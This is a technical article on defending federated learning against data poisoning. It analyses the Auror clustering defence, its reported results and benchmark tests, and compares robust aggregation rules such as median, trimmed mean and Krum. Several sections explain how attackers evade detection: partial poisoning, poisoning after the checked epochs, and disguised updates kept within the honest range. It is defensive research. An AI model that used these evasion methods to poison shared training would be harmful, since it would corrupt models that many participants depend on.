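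Features B, C and D all pass the threshold. On B and D, the smaller cluster contains exactly the three attackers. Feature C has the values from the k-means example, where participant 4 has a value of 19 and falls in the attackers' cluster, perhaps because the privacy noise raised its value. These four are still fewer than half of the participants, so the server marks them all as suspicious.

The attackers, participants 8, 9 and 10, are suspicious on all three indicative features, and participant 4 is suspicious on one (33%). Since the threshold τ is 50%, the server excludes the attackers and retrains the model with the other seven participants, including participant 4.

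The example also shows that the result is sensitive to α. If the server had used the traffic-sign threshold of 0.0045, feature A would have counted as indicative and participant 4 would have been suspicious on 2 of 4 features. That is exactly half, so one more unlucky split would have led to exclusion.

### Why every indicative feature came from the final layer

With 30% of participants malicious, Auror selected 64 indicative features when attackers tried to make the model read 7 as 8, and 67 when they tried to make it read 1 as 4. On the traffic signs, it selected 36 for the attack on the bicycle sign and 55 for the attack on the speed limit sign.

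All of these features were in the network's final layer, which computes a score for each class. In the traffic-sign network, this layer has 64 weights and one bias for each of 43 classes, or 2,795 parameters. So only 1% to 2% of the layer's parameters separated the participants clearly enough to count as one of these features.

Shen and colleagues explain that the final layer has the most influence on the result, so poisoning changes its parameters most. The formula for the gradient makes this more precise. A network for ten digits produces ten scores, o₀ to o₉, and usually converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

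p_i = e^(o_i) / Σ_j e^(o_j)

The usual loss for such a network is the cross-entropy, −log p_c, where c is the label in the training data. It is small when the network gives the labelled class a high probability. Substituting the formula for p_c gives

loss = log Σ_j e^(o_j) − o_c

The slope of the first term with respect to the score o_i is p_i. The second term adds −1 if i is the labelled class and nothing otherwise. The result, which Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, also derive, is

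slope for o_i = p_i − y_i

where y_i is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class.

Each class has its own bias, a constant that the network adds to that class's score, like b in the spam filter. Raising the bias slightly raises the score by the same amount, so the slope for the bias is also p_i − y_i. Averaged over all of a participant's examples, it becomes

mean probability the network gives to class i − share of examples with label i

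An untrained network with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1. An honest participant with equal numbers of every digit has a label share of 0.1 for each, so the slopes are about 0. An attacker who labels everything 3 has a label share of 1 for that class and 0 for the others, so the slope is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for class 3 and 0.1 − 0 = +0.1 for every other class.

If the attacker poisons only a share r of the data and leaves the rest balanced, the share of examples with label 3 is r + 0.1(1 − r). The slope for class 3 is then −0.9r.

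| Participant | Bias slope for class 3 (the target) | Bias slope for each other class |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious, half the data poisoned | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| Malicious, all the data poisoned | −0.9 | +0.1 |

These numbers only illustrate the pattern. The values in Shen and colleagues' charts are far smaller, and their participants clip parameter changes and add noise before uploading them, so the numbers here need not match theirs in size or sign.

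The weights in the final layer follow the same pattern. The slope for a weight is (p_i − y_i) · a, where a is the output of the hidden unit that the weight connects to class i. If a is close to zero, honest and malicious participants send similar values for that weight, whatever their labels. This is probably one reason only some of the final layer's parameters were indicative.

Parameters in earlier layers affect all the scores, so their slopes mix the errors from every class. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* that early layers also tend to detect general patterns that are useful for many classes.

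Two of Shen and colleagues' charts show the difference in the attack that makes 7 look like 8. For one weight in the first hidden layer, both groups' values stay within about 0.001 of zero and are indistinguishable over ten epochs. For the bias of the eighth output, the values are about ten times larger and the groups separate. The eighth output stands for 8, the attack's target, if the numbering starts at 0, or for 7, its source, if the numbering starts at 1.

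Jebreel and colleagues measured the same effect in a much larger network, with about 11 million parameters. They had one participant train honestly on CIFAR-10 photographs, then train again after relabelling its cats as dogs, and measured the angle between the two updates. An angle of 0 degrees would mean both updates changed the parameters in exactly the same direction.

| Part of the update | Size, honest | Size, poisoned | Angle between them |
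|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.4° |
| Final layer | 73 | 100 | 69° |
| Outputs for cat and dog only | 23 | 64 | 115° |
| The other eight outputs | 55 | 66 | 18° |

A server that compared whole updates would have detected almost no difference. *FL-Defender* (2022) adds that even the final layer contains many values unrelated to the attack, which can make detection harder. Auror largely avoids this problem because it tests each value separately, so ordinary values can't dilute a large difference in one bias.

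### Why the early epochs are useful

The gradients from honest and malicious participants become more similar if the attack starts to work. At first, the attacker's labels conflict with the model's predictions and produce large gradients. Once the model has learned to classify a 1 as a 3, the labels match its predictions and the gradients are small.

For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose a fully trained model classifies every digit correctly except 1, which it labels as 3 with probability m, where m is the share of 1s in the combined data that are falsely labelled 3. An attacker's bias slope for class 3 is then m − 1. An honest participant's is +0.1m, because the model gives class 3 too much probability on the tenth of their images that are 1s.

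For the attacks on digits, m was about 53% with three attackers and 81% with nine. The distance between honest and malicious slopes would therefore fall from 0.9 at the start to 0.52 with three attackers and 0.27 with nine. The more attackers there are, the harder each one is to detect late in training, so looking at the early epochs is sensible.

Jebreel and colleagues found that the gradients for the source and target outputs stayed larger than the others throughout training. This is consistent with the calculation, because participants in their attack kept the rest of their data and made no copies. Correct labels therefore remained in the majority, and the model never fully learned the false ones.

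### What the server learns about honest participants

Auror can find attackers because an update reveals which labels a participant trained on. That information is also sensitive for honest participants. If the labels are diagnoses, a hospital's update could reveal how common each disease is among its patients.

Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen used the formula for the slopes to recover labels deliberately. For a single training example, only the labelled class has a negative slope, so anyone who sees the gradient can identify the label. Their method recovered labels with 100% accuracy on three image datasets. It needs a separate gradient for every example, but *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (2021) applies the same formula to recover labels from batches.

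Differential privacy doesn't necessarily prevent Auror from working, because Shokri and Shmatikov's guarantee covers one example at a time. Noise can hide whether one image was in the data while leaving the overall mix of labels visible. But noise strong enough to hide that mix would also hide the attackers from Auror.

### Detection and accuracy in the original tests

Shen and colleagues tested Auror against the attacks on digits and traffic signs, again with 30 participants. It identified every malicious participant when they made up between 10% and 30% of the total, a detection rate of 100%. The results after retraining were:

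| Task | Malicious participants | Attack success rate | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10% | below 5% | 0 points |
| Digits | 20% | below 5% | 1 point |
| Digits | 30% | below 5% | 3 points |
| Bicycle sign as wild animals | 10% | 1% | 0 points |
| Bicycle sign as wild animals | 20% | 2% | 0 points |
| Bicycle sign as wild animals | 30% | 2% | 0 points |

This is a large improvement over training without a defence. When 30% of participants were malicious, their undefended attacks had an average success rate of 96% on the digits and lowered accuracy by 24 points.

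The remaining success rates may reflect only the model's ordinary errors. Even without poison, the digit model mislabelled 14% of images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, each digit would account for about 1.6%, and the rate would be higher for pairs that look alike. Shen and colleagues don't report how often the unpoisoned model made the specific mistakes the attacks aimed to cause, so these can't be subtracted from the success rates.

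The 3-point drop in accuracy is probably a result of training on less data, since excluding nine participants leaves 42,000 of the 60,000 images. It could also be variation between training runs, as the paper gives no range for these figures.

Detection rate counts only the attackers, so a server that excluded everybody would also score 100%. Shen and colleagues don't say how many honest participants Auror wrongly excluded in total. The small accuracy drops suggest there were few or none, as do two examples in the paper. When the attackers tried to make the model misread 7 as 8, two honest participants were suspicious on 3 of 64 indicative features, or 5%. In the speed-limit attack with 10% of participants malicious, two honest participants were suspicious on 2 of 9, or 22%.

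Both figures are below 50%, but the margin is narrower with few indicative features. An honest participant would be excluded in the digit attack if it landed in the wrong cluster for 33 of the 64 features, but in the traffic-sign attack five of the nine would be enough.

The speed-limit attack produced 55 indicative features with nine attackers and only nine features with three. K-means itself may be part of the reason. If two groups of n₁ and n₂ participants have means a distance d apart, separating them reduces the sum of squares by

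(n₁ · n₂ / n) · d²

With 30 participants, this is 6.3d² for nine attackers and 2.7d² for three. A smaller group of attackers must therefore be further from the honest participants before k-means separates the two groups rather than splitting the honest participants by their ordinary variation. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that Auror needs a minimum number of attackers, which depends on the dataset, to detect them accurately.

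### A later test by another team

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, wrote their own version of Auror and tested it against seven attacks, including label flipping and several kinds of backdoor, some of which also enlarge or otherwise alter the update. They ran the tests with participants taking either one gradient step per round or several. The table gives averages over the seven attacks when participants had IID data.

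| Dataset and training | Attack success, plain averaging | Attack success, Auror | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, Auror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one step | 77.7% | 13.4% | 95.2% | 84.7% |
| MNIST, several steps | 90.9% | 19.1% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one step | 72.2% | 8.7% | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, several steps | 41.6% | 17.9% | 66.5% | 75.5% |

These results are good evidence that Auror's basic idea works beyond the original experiments, because they cover a harder image dataset, larger networks and attacks that Shen and colleagues never considered. The attacks' success rates are higher than the original "below 5%", as expected with stronger attacks. In one of the four settings, accuracy under attack was more than ten points lower with Auror than with plain averaging.

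However, the test isn't an exact replication. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe a version that clusters participants on the indicative features and keeps the majority cluster, but they don't mention counting how often each participant is suspicious. They also don't report how many attackers it identified, so a low average could include a few attacks that mostly succeeded.

In their timings with a small network on MNIST, Auror took 194 times as long as plain averaging because it clusters every value separately. Averaging is very fast, so this might be acceptable for a few dozen organisations, but the number of clusterings grows with the number of parameters. Checking only the final layer would avoid most of the clustering, and in the original experiments it would have found all the same indicative features.

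### How demanding were the original tests?

Shen and colleagues gave every participant the same number of images, but they don't say how they divided the images. If they did so at random, as seems likely, the attackers were unusually easy to find. The share of any one digit among an honest participant's 2,000 images would typically vary by only about 0.7 percentage points around 10%, while an attacker who labels everything 3 has a 100% share of 3s. The bias formula would then give starting slopes typically within about 0.01 of zero for honest participants and −0.9 for the attacker. Privacy noise blurs this difference, but the starting gap is so large that a detection rate of 100% isn't surprising.

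Real participants rarely have such similar data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that Auror is likely to discard contributions from many unusual but honest participants, and that Shen and colleagues didn't measure how much this would reduce accuracy. They couldn't have measured it with randomly divided data, because no honest participant would have been unusual. The 2020 survey *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* lists Auror as suitable only for IID data.

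The same survey lists Auror as a defence against untargeted but not targeted poisoning. This seems to be a mistake, since all the attacks in the Auror paper were targeted.

The tests were also small. They used thirty participants, a plausible number for a group of hospitals but not for a system that trains on phones. They covered two datasets and, for traffic signs, only two of the many possible attacks. According to the abstract, accuracy is "nearly unchanged when operating in the absence of attacks", but the results sections don't include a run with no malicious participants. Such a run would have shown whether Auror wrongly flags honest participants.

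Choosing α is a more basic problem. Shen and colleagues say that α depends on the distribution of the training data, which the server can't see. They give the value they used for each dataset but don't explain how they found it. The digit threshold is more than four times the traffic-sign threshold, so a value that works for one task can't be assumed to work for another. Jebreel and colleagues also criticise Auror for requiring prior knowledge of how the training data are distributed.

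Experimenters could easily choose α after running a known attack and seeing how far apart the clusters are. Shen and colleagues don't say whether they chose α this way, but if they did, their detection rates would be higher than a server could expect against an unknown attack.

A server could instead train once with participants it trusts, record the largest distance between cluster centres, and set α slightly above it. This would need enough trusted participants whose data resemble everyone else's. The trial run would also have to use the same network, step size, clipping and noise as the real training, since these all affect the size of the uploaded values. If the server calibrated α on participants it didn't know, attackers among them could raise the largest distance, and therefore the detection threshold.

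## When does Auror fail?

Auror reached its 100% detection rates when attackers poisoned all their data and the server could read every update. The honest participants probably also had very similar data. Auror works less well outside these conditions. Attackers can mix poisoned data with honest data or make their updates look ordinary, and honest participants with unusual data can look like attackers. Encryption can also hide individual updates from the server.

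### Poisoning only part of the data

Shen and colleagues expected attackers to try to hide by poisoning less data. Attackers can use fewer malicious participants or have each one poison only part of its data. Shen and colleagues argue that both methods make the attack too weak to achieve its goal.

When one of 30 participants was malicious and all of that participant's data were poisoned, Auror still had a 100% detection rate on the handwritten digits. For the bicycle sign, the rate fell to 60%, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time and lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

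Partial poisoning was a better way to hide. In this test, the attackers wanted the model to read 5 as 3:

| Malicious participants | 14% of their data poisoned | 18% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% detected, 21% success | 100% detected, 20% success | 100% detected, 21% success |
| 20% | 0% detected, 34% success | 100% detected, 38% success | 100% detected, 45% success |
| 30% | 74% detected, 54% success | 100% detected, 69% success | 100% detected, 68% success |

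Shen and colleagues don't say whether they measured attack success before or after excluding the attackers. They probably measured it before, because it reaches 69% even where Auror detected every attacker, while retraining without the attackers brought it below 5% in the main tests. If so, the attacks in the two right-hand columns would do little harm in practice.

However, Auror flagged no one when 20% of participants were malicious and 14% of their data was poisoned. The server would have kept a model that misclassifies 34% of 5s as 3s, about seven times the 5% maximum after successful detection. Poisoned images made up only 2.8% of all training images (20% of 14%). If every participant started with about 200 images of each digit, roughly a quarter of the 5s had the wrong label.

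Accuracy fell by only 3 points, about as much as if the model had misread a third of the images of one of the ten digits. When the same number of attackers poisoned all of their data, accuracy fell by 16 points on average. Partial poisoning is also harder to notice in routine accuracy figures, because the attackers still contribute useful training on the other digits.

Detection jumps from 0% to 100% between 14% and 18% poison, which is consistent with a fixed threshold. According to the bias formula, the gap between honest and malicious values grows in proportion to the share of poisoned data, so a small increase in that share can push the gap past the threshold α. The results at 14% are harder to explain, because detection was 33% with three attackers, 0% with six and 74% with nine. Shen and colleagues call these figures averages but don't say how many runs they averaged, and a few unlucky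 runs could have caused the dip at six.

The traffic-sign results are for the attack that makes the model mistake the bicycle sign for the wild-animal sign:

| Malicious participants | 50% of their data poisoned | 70% poisoned | 90% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% detected, 31% success | 70% detected, 13% success | 100% detected, 22% success |
| 30% | 100% detected, 16% success | 96% detected, 60% success | 100% detected, 32% success |

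Hiding was much easier on this task. When 20% of participants were malicious, they could poison half of their data and Auror still missed most of them. The success rates follow no clear pattern, and the attack that was hardest to detect was more successful than the two in the same row that were easier to detect. Success also varied widely between runs, so these figures aren't evidence for or against the claim that hiding weakens an attack. The tests didn't cover attackers who poisoned less than half of their data.

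### Is an evading attacker's effect "bounded"?

In the abstract of the Auror paper, Shen and colleagues promise "a strong guarantee against evasion" and say that the effectiveness of an attacker who evades detection is bounded. They support this with measurements on one pair of digits and one pair of signs, not with a proof. They also write that even an optimal strategy couldn't do better, but they describe no search for one. Their attackers used the same copying method throughout and varied only the amount of poison and the number of participants.

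The threshold does limit how far attackers can move a single parameter. Suppose that they keep every feature from becoming indicative, and that k-means always finds the best split. The sum-of-squares formula then implies that a fraction f of malicious participants can shift the average value of a feature by at most

(α / 2) · √(f / (1 − f))

With f at 20% and α at 0.02, the limit is 0.005. The success rate is hard to predict from this limit, because a network has thousands of parameters, training repeats the shift many times, and there is no simple way to convert changes in parameters into a number of misread digits. Attackers can also exceed the limit on some features, because Auror excludes only participants who are suspicious on more than half of the indicative ones.

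Partial poisoning is less effective than full poisoning on the digits. With 20% malicious participants, the hidden attack had a 34% success rate, compared with an average of 91% over all pairs of digits when the attackers poisoned all their data. Shen and colleagues conclude that the hidden attackers fail to achieve their goal. But a spammer would still benefit from getting a third of his messages through, and a car that misreads a third of stop signs is not safe.

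### Waiting until the check is over

Auror also misses an attacker who behaves honestly for the first ten epochs and poisons later, because it clusters only the values from those epochs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that Auror assumes the attacker poisons every round, whereas their own backdoor needed only one round. They add that federated models keep learning after deployment, so a malicious participant can always try again.

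Auror could repeat the check throughout training, but this would take more computation, and each check would have less evidence if it used only one round. Suppose Auror treats ten epochs as ten coordinates, as its charts suggest. An attacker who differs from the others by 0.01 in every epoch is 0.01 × √10 = 0.032 away from them, which is above the digit threshold of 0.02. In a single epoch, the distance is only 0.01, which is below the threshold. A repeated check would still catch a large one-off update, but it would need a lower threshold to catch small ones, and would then flag more honest participants by mistake.

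### Making a malicious update look ordinary

Shen and colleagues consider only attackers who poison their data. An attacker who edits the update directly can keep its values within the range that honest participants send.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe several attacks of this kind. The best known is *A Little Is Enough*, which Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg published in 2019. Honest updates differ from one another, so a small change to each value can pass as normal variation. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published two attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, that apply the same idea to the whole update by keeping the malicious update no further from the honest ones than some honest ones are from each other.

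An invented example shows why this defeats Auror. Seven honest participants send the following values for one feature, in thousandths:

−8, −5, −2, 0, 2, 5, 8

The seven honest users' values average 0. Three attackers each send 7, which is within the honest range. K-means puts −8, −5, −2 and 0 in one cluster and the other six values in the second. The cluster centres are 9.75 apart, compared with 8.75 without the attackers. Both distances are well below the digit threshold of 20, so Auror ignores the feature, even though the attackers have raised the average to 2.1.

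Lowering the threshold makes things worse. At 4.5, the threshold used for traffic signs, the feature would count as indicative, and the smaller cluster would contain four honest participants and no attackers.

A shift of 2.1 can do harm even when values range from −8 to 8, because training depends on the average, which is often much smaller than the differences between participants, especially late in training. If every honest value in the example were lower by 1, the honest average would be −1, but the average including the attackers would be +1.4. The parameter would move in the wrong direction, and the attackers can repeat this in every round and for many parameters.

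Auror should work better against Min-Max and Min-Sum than against *A Little Is Enough*. Min-Max and Min-Sum limit only an update's overall distance from the others, so the update can still differ sharply on a few parameters. Auror would detect those differences because it tests each parameter separately. *A Little Is Enough* limits the change to every value, so no parameter differs sharply.

These attacks usually assume that the attacker can see the honest updates, or at least knows how much they vary. Shen and colleagues' attackers can't see anyone else's data, but if the data are IID, they can estimate the honest range by training on their own clean data, which come from the same distribution as everyone else's. Honest behaviour is therefore easy to imitate when the data are IID, even though ordinary poison is also easy to detect in that case.

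Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a more general approach, in which the attacker trains the malicious model to do well on the normal task, the backdoor and the server's test for unusual updates at the same time. If the test measures the size of an update, colluding attackers can also divide one large change among themselves. With five malicious participants out of 100, each update looked normal in size and the backdoor still worked half the time. This is evidence against checks on an update's overall size, which Auror doesn't measure, and they report no test of Auror itself. They also wrongly state that Auror assumes a single attacker, when Shen and colleagues allow a colluding minority.

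Defenders can reply that an attacker who stays within the honest range can't do much damage if honest updates are nearly identical. Zhang, Liu and colleagues agree that too many constraints can weaken an attack, and their results on handwritten digits fit this view. When participants had IID data and took one step per round, accuracy averaged over many defences fell from about 97% with no attack to between 87% and 89% under *A Little Is Enough*, Min-Max and Min-Sum. With non-IID data, where honest updates vary more, it fell from about 94% to between 26% and 32%. On CIFAR-10 the same attacks lowered accuracy by at most 8 points with IID data and 13 with non-IID data, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

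### How Auror did in a benchmark

These figures come from FLPoison, an open-source benchmark that Zhang, Liu and colleagues built because researchers had usually tested each defence on its own, against only a few attacks. It combines 15 attacks with 17 defences, two datasets, two training methods and both IID and non-IID data, for 2,040 settings in total. It uses LeNet-5, a small, old network, for MNIST and the much larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

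Participants take one gradient step per round in FedSGD and several in FedOpt, which with the benchmark's settings amounts to federated averaging with equal weights. All participants take part in every round. In the FedOpt runs, 4 of 20 participants were malicious. The FedSGD runs appear to have had 24 malicious participants out of 50, which would be 48%, far more than the 10% to 30% in the original Auror tests. A separate comparison varied the number of malicious participants from 5 to 24 out of 50 but didn't include Auror, so the benchmark can't show how many it takes to make Auror fail.

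Eight of the attacks alter the update directly and aim to lower accuracy. They include the three disguised attacks and cruder ones, such as sending random numbers or reversing the sign of every value. The table shows the average accuracy under all eight:

| Dataset and method | IID: averaging | IID: Auror | Non-IID: averaging | Non-IID: Auror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedSGD | 71.2% | 85.6% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
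| MNIST, FedOpt | 75.1% | 88.2% | 56.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD | 57.4% | 65.9% | 51.1% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10, FedOpt | 63.5% | 67.5% | 56.8% | 61.2% |

With IID data, Auror improves accuracy by 4 to 14 points, a respectable result against attacks it wasn't designed for. The paper doesn't break Auror's results down by attack, so these averages don't show how well it handles disguised updates.

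Zhang, Liu and colleagues note that the crude attacks also work well against simple outlier detection such as Auror's. This is surprising, because random numbers should be easy to notice. The attacks probably succeed because Auror splits participants into only two clusters and relies on the attackers being together in one of them. Suppose seven honest participants send values near 0 and three attackers send 90, 30 and −80. The best split isolates the 90 and leaves the other two attackers with the honest majority. The random values are different on the next feature, so a different attacker may be isolated. Each attacker can therefore stay below the 50% limit.

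### Honest participants who look like attackers

When participants have non-IID data, an honest participant can produce the same values that expose an attacker. At the start of training, an attacker who relabels every image as 3 has a bias slope of −0.9 for class 3 and +0.1 for every other class. An honest participant whose images are all genuine 3s has the same slopes.

The weights in the final layer could still differ, because they also depend on how the hidden layers respond to each image, and a 1 labelled 3 doesn't look like a 3. But the server has no information about which hidden units respond to which digit, so it can't identify which response is suspicious.

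The outcome depends on how the rest of the data are divided. In one hypothetical case, 30 participants have 2,000 images each. Twenty-one are honest and have balanced data, three are honest and have only 3s, and six are attackers who label everything 3. The last two groups send identical values for every bias, and these differ from the values the other 21 send. Auror therefore marks all nine as suspicious each time and excludes them. This removes every attacker, but also the three honest participants with only 3s, who together held 6,000 of the 10,200 genuine 3s. The retrained model will probably be worse at recognising 3s, which helps anyone who wanted them misread.

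Now suppose that all the honest participants are specialists, two for each digit, and that the same six attackers join them. On the bias for class 3, the smaller cluster contains the six attackers and the two participants with genuine 3s. On the bias for each other class, it contains that digit's two specialists. Each of the 26 participants is therefore suspicious on one bias in ten, well below the 50% limit, so Auror excludes no one and the attack goes ahead.

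Most real data lie between these extremes, but even moderate differences can hide partial poisoning. If an attacker with balanced data poisons 20% of them, 28% of the attacker's examples are labelled 3. The benchmark's non-IID data use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random proportions, with a setting of 0.5. If each participant's mix of ten labels follows this distribution, about 9% of honest participants have at least 28% of their images in any given class. Across ten classes, an honest participant has on average about one class with a share that large, and so looks like a partial poisoner of that class.

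Against the benchmark's seven attacks that start from poisoned data, Auror did well when participants had IID data. With non-IID data, most of the protection disappeared:

| Dataset and method | Success, Auror, IID | Success, Auror, non-IID | Success, averaging, non-IID | Accuracy, Auror, non-IID | Accuracy, averaging, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedSGD | 13.4% | 67.7% | 62.5% | 94.6% | 94.7% |
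| MNIST, FedOpt | 19.1% | 68.4% | 75.7% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD | 8.7% | 22.8% | 62.0% | 44.3% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10, FedOpt | 17.9% | 56.7% | 55.8% | 74.2% | 69.5% |

In two of the four non-IID settings, attacks were slightly more successful with Auror than with plain averaging, by 5.2 and 0.9 points. These differences could be chance, but Auror can do harm by excluding honest participants. If four of 20 participants are malicious and the server wrongly excludes six honest ones, the attackers' share rises from 20% to 29%.

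On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, Auror did cut the attack success rate from 62.0% to 22.8%, but accuracy was almost 11 points lower than with plain averaging, probably because the server also excluded many useful participants. Against the eight attacks that alter updates directly, Auror's accuracy in this setting was 28.7%, compared with 51.1% for plain averaging.

Auror could be restricted to cases where participants have similar data. Shen and colleagues tested it in roughly that situation, and it might suit a company that trains on logs from many identical machines. But a server can't easily check whether the data are similar without seeing them. Restricting training to similar participants would also remove much of the reason for collaborating, which is to learn from data that no single participant has.

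Checking how well each participant's model performs doesn't solve the problem either. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 with honest participants, starting from a shared model that was already 91% accurate. Of the 100 participants, 28 submitted at least one model that was only 10% accurate, no better than guessing, though none did so every time. Training on their unbalanced data had temporarily made the model inaccurate on other classes. A server that rejected every unusual contribution would have rejected these honest ones too.

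Another defence, FoolsGold, looks for the opposite pattern. If honest participants have varied data, their updates should differ, while attackers who share a goal should send unusually similar updates. This helps only if there are several attackers who don't deliberately vary their updates, and it could penalise honest participants with similar data.

### When the server can't see individual updates

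Auror needs to see what each participant sends, but many federated systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the total.

In a simplified version, three participants want to add up the values 2, 4 and −30, and the third is an attacker. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to their value and the other subtracts. If the secrets are 60, 45 and 80, the participants could send −13, −16 and 5. These add up to −24, the correct total, because every secret is added once and subtracted once. But the server can't tell which participant had an unusual value. Clustering the numbers it receives wouldn't help, because they are essentially random, and here the attacker's 5 is if anything the least suspicious.

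Bagdasaryan and colleagues' first objection to Auror is that the server must not see individual updates, because updates leak information about the data behind them. They admit that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, since nobody can detect an abnormal update or trace it to its sender.

### Clustering updates that are split between two servers

Some later systems try to find attackers without showing any one server a complete update. *DP2Guard* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing each update between two servers. The system is meant for networks of industrial devices, such as factory sensors.

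A device with a gradient value of −30 might send 412 to one server and −442 to the other. Each number is meaningless alone, but together they give the true value. The servers then look for attackers as follows:

1. The first server works out the average of the shares it has received and subtracts it from each one. It sends the results to the second server.
2. The second server does the same with its own shares and adds the two sets together. The random parts cancel, which leaves each participant's gradient minus the average gradient.
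3. For every participant, it calculates two scores. One measures how far the gradient lies along the direction in which the participants differ most. The other is the participant's median cosine similarity to everyone else, which measures whether their gradients point the same way.
4. It uses k-means to split the participants into two clusters according to these scores. If the clusters are far enough apart, it treats the smaller one as malicious.

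DP2Guard's last step closely resembles Auror, but the threshold isn't fixed. It compares the distance between the two cluster centres with a constant multiple of the average spread inside the clusters. This addresses the problem of choosing α for a new task, and should prevent the server from excluding people when everyone is honest. Disguised updates remain a problem, because attackers who stay within the normal spread still don't form a separate cluster. The paper also describes the method inconsistently. Its text describes k-means with this threshold, but its summary of the algorithm uses mean shift clustering with no threshold.

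DP2Guard also responds to attackers who misbehave only occasionally. Each participant has a trust score, which the server updates every round:

new trust = β · old trust + (1 − β) · score for this round

The score for a round is close to 1 for participants near the centre of the honest cluster and close to 0 for those far away. Participants with more trust have more influence on the model. How much this helps depends on β. If β were 0.9, a participant with full trust who sent one obviously malicious update would still have a trust score of about 0.9. According to the paper, the server leaves suspected attackers out of the total, but the paper's formula for the total includes everybody, weighted by trust. Taken literally, the formula would give that malicious update nearly full weight.

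Han and colleagues tested DP2Guard on both IID and non-IID data and report that it resists four poisoning attacks. It also has less overhead than secure aggregation that relies on pairwise secrets. Fifty devices would need 1,225 such secrets, while each device in DP2Guard generates its own random numbers without coordinating with the others.

The system assumes that at most half of the participants are malicious. It also assumes that the two servers follow the procedure and never share what they know, because together they could read everything. Two departments of one company would hardly count as independent, so a second organisation would have to run one of the servers. The results are stored on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter, and more than two thirds of the computers that maintain it must be trustworthy.

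The privacy protection also seems to have a gap. After step 2, the second server has the difference between each participant's gradient and the average. In the example with 2, 4 and −30, the average is −8, so the differences are 10, 12 and −22. From these, the server can already calculate how any two participants' gradients differ. The system then publishes the round's combined gradient and each participant's weight. If all the weights are equal, the combined gradient is the average, −8, and the server can add it to the differences to recover the original gradients.

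Unequal weights don't prevent this. Write h_i for participant i's gradient minus the average and τ_i for their weight, where the weights add up to 1. Then

average gradient = published gradient − Σ τ_i · h_i

The second server has every value on the right-hand side, so it can apparently recover every participant's gradient without help from the first server. Han and colleagues offer a proof that neither server gains any information about individual gradients, but it doesn't cover this calculation. If the calculation is correct, DP2Guard catches attackers in much the same way as Auror does, by giving one server access to everyone's updates.

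## Which other defences protect collaborative training, and how do they compare?

Auror tries to identify the malicious participants and then trains again without them. Many other defences don't identify attackers, and only change how the server combines the updates so that a bad one does less harm. Any defence needs something to judge an update against, such as what most participants sent, how closely participants resemble one another, a clean dataset at the server, or tests run by other participants.

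### Replacing the average

Suppose five participants send these values for one parameter:

0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 10

The mean is 2.8, although four of the five values are close to 1. The median, or middle value, is 1.0. A trimmed mean drops the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest, so with k = 1 it is (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1) ÷ 3 = 1.03. If the attacker sends 10,000 instead of 10, the mean rises to about 2,001, but the median and the trimmed mean stay the same.

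The server applies one of these rules to each parameter separately. Both rules need an honest majority. The trimmed mean also needs k to be at least the number of attackers, and the server has to guess that number.

Krum, a rule that Blanchard and colleagues published in 2017, compares whole updates. It gives each update g_i a score,

s_i = Σ ‖g_i − g_j‖²

where the sum covers the n − f − 2 updates closest to g_i, n is the number of participants and f is the largest number of attackers the server expects. The update with the lowest score becomes the combined update for that round. In the example, with f = 1, Krum compares each value with its two nearest neighbours. The scores are 0.02 for 0.9 and 1.1, 0.01 for each 1.0 and about 160 for 10, so Krum picks 1.0. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest scores. Another rule uses the geometric median, the point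 with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

These rules reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks, because they discard honest participants' updates. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) trained a model on CIFAR-10 photographs with non-IID data and no attack. The error rate was 16% with plain averaging, 24% with the trimmed mean, 25% with the median and 54% with Krum, which uses only one participant's update per round.

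Attackers can also design an update to defeat a particular rule. An attack by Fang and colleagues searches for the most harmful update that Krum will still choose. When 20% of participants used it on IID handwritten digits, Krum's error rate rose from 10% to 90%. On non-IID digits, a version aimed at the other two rules raised the median's error rate from 6% to 43% and the trimmed mean's from 6% to 23%. The attackers in these tests could see every honest update, so the results are close to the worst case.

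### When no participant is typical

Non-IID data cause a more basic problem. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give an example in which about half of the participants send +1 and the others send −1. ("Byzantine" participants are those who might send anything.) The true average is about 0, but the median and Krum each give +1 or −1, because no participant sent anything in between.

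They showed the effect on handwritten digits. One experiment had no attackers, but some digits were much rarer than others and participants had different digits. In another, the digits were equally common and five of 25 participants carried out a "mimic" attack, in which all attackers copy the same honest participant's update. The server can't filter out these copies because the update is genuine.

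| Rule | Accuracy, no attackers, rare digits | Accuracy, mimic attack | Accuracy, mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% | 91.2% |

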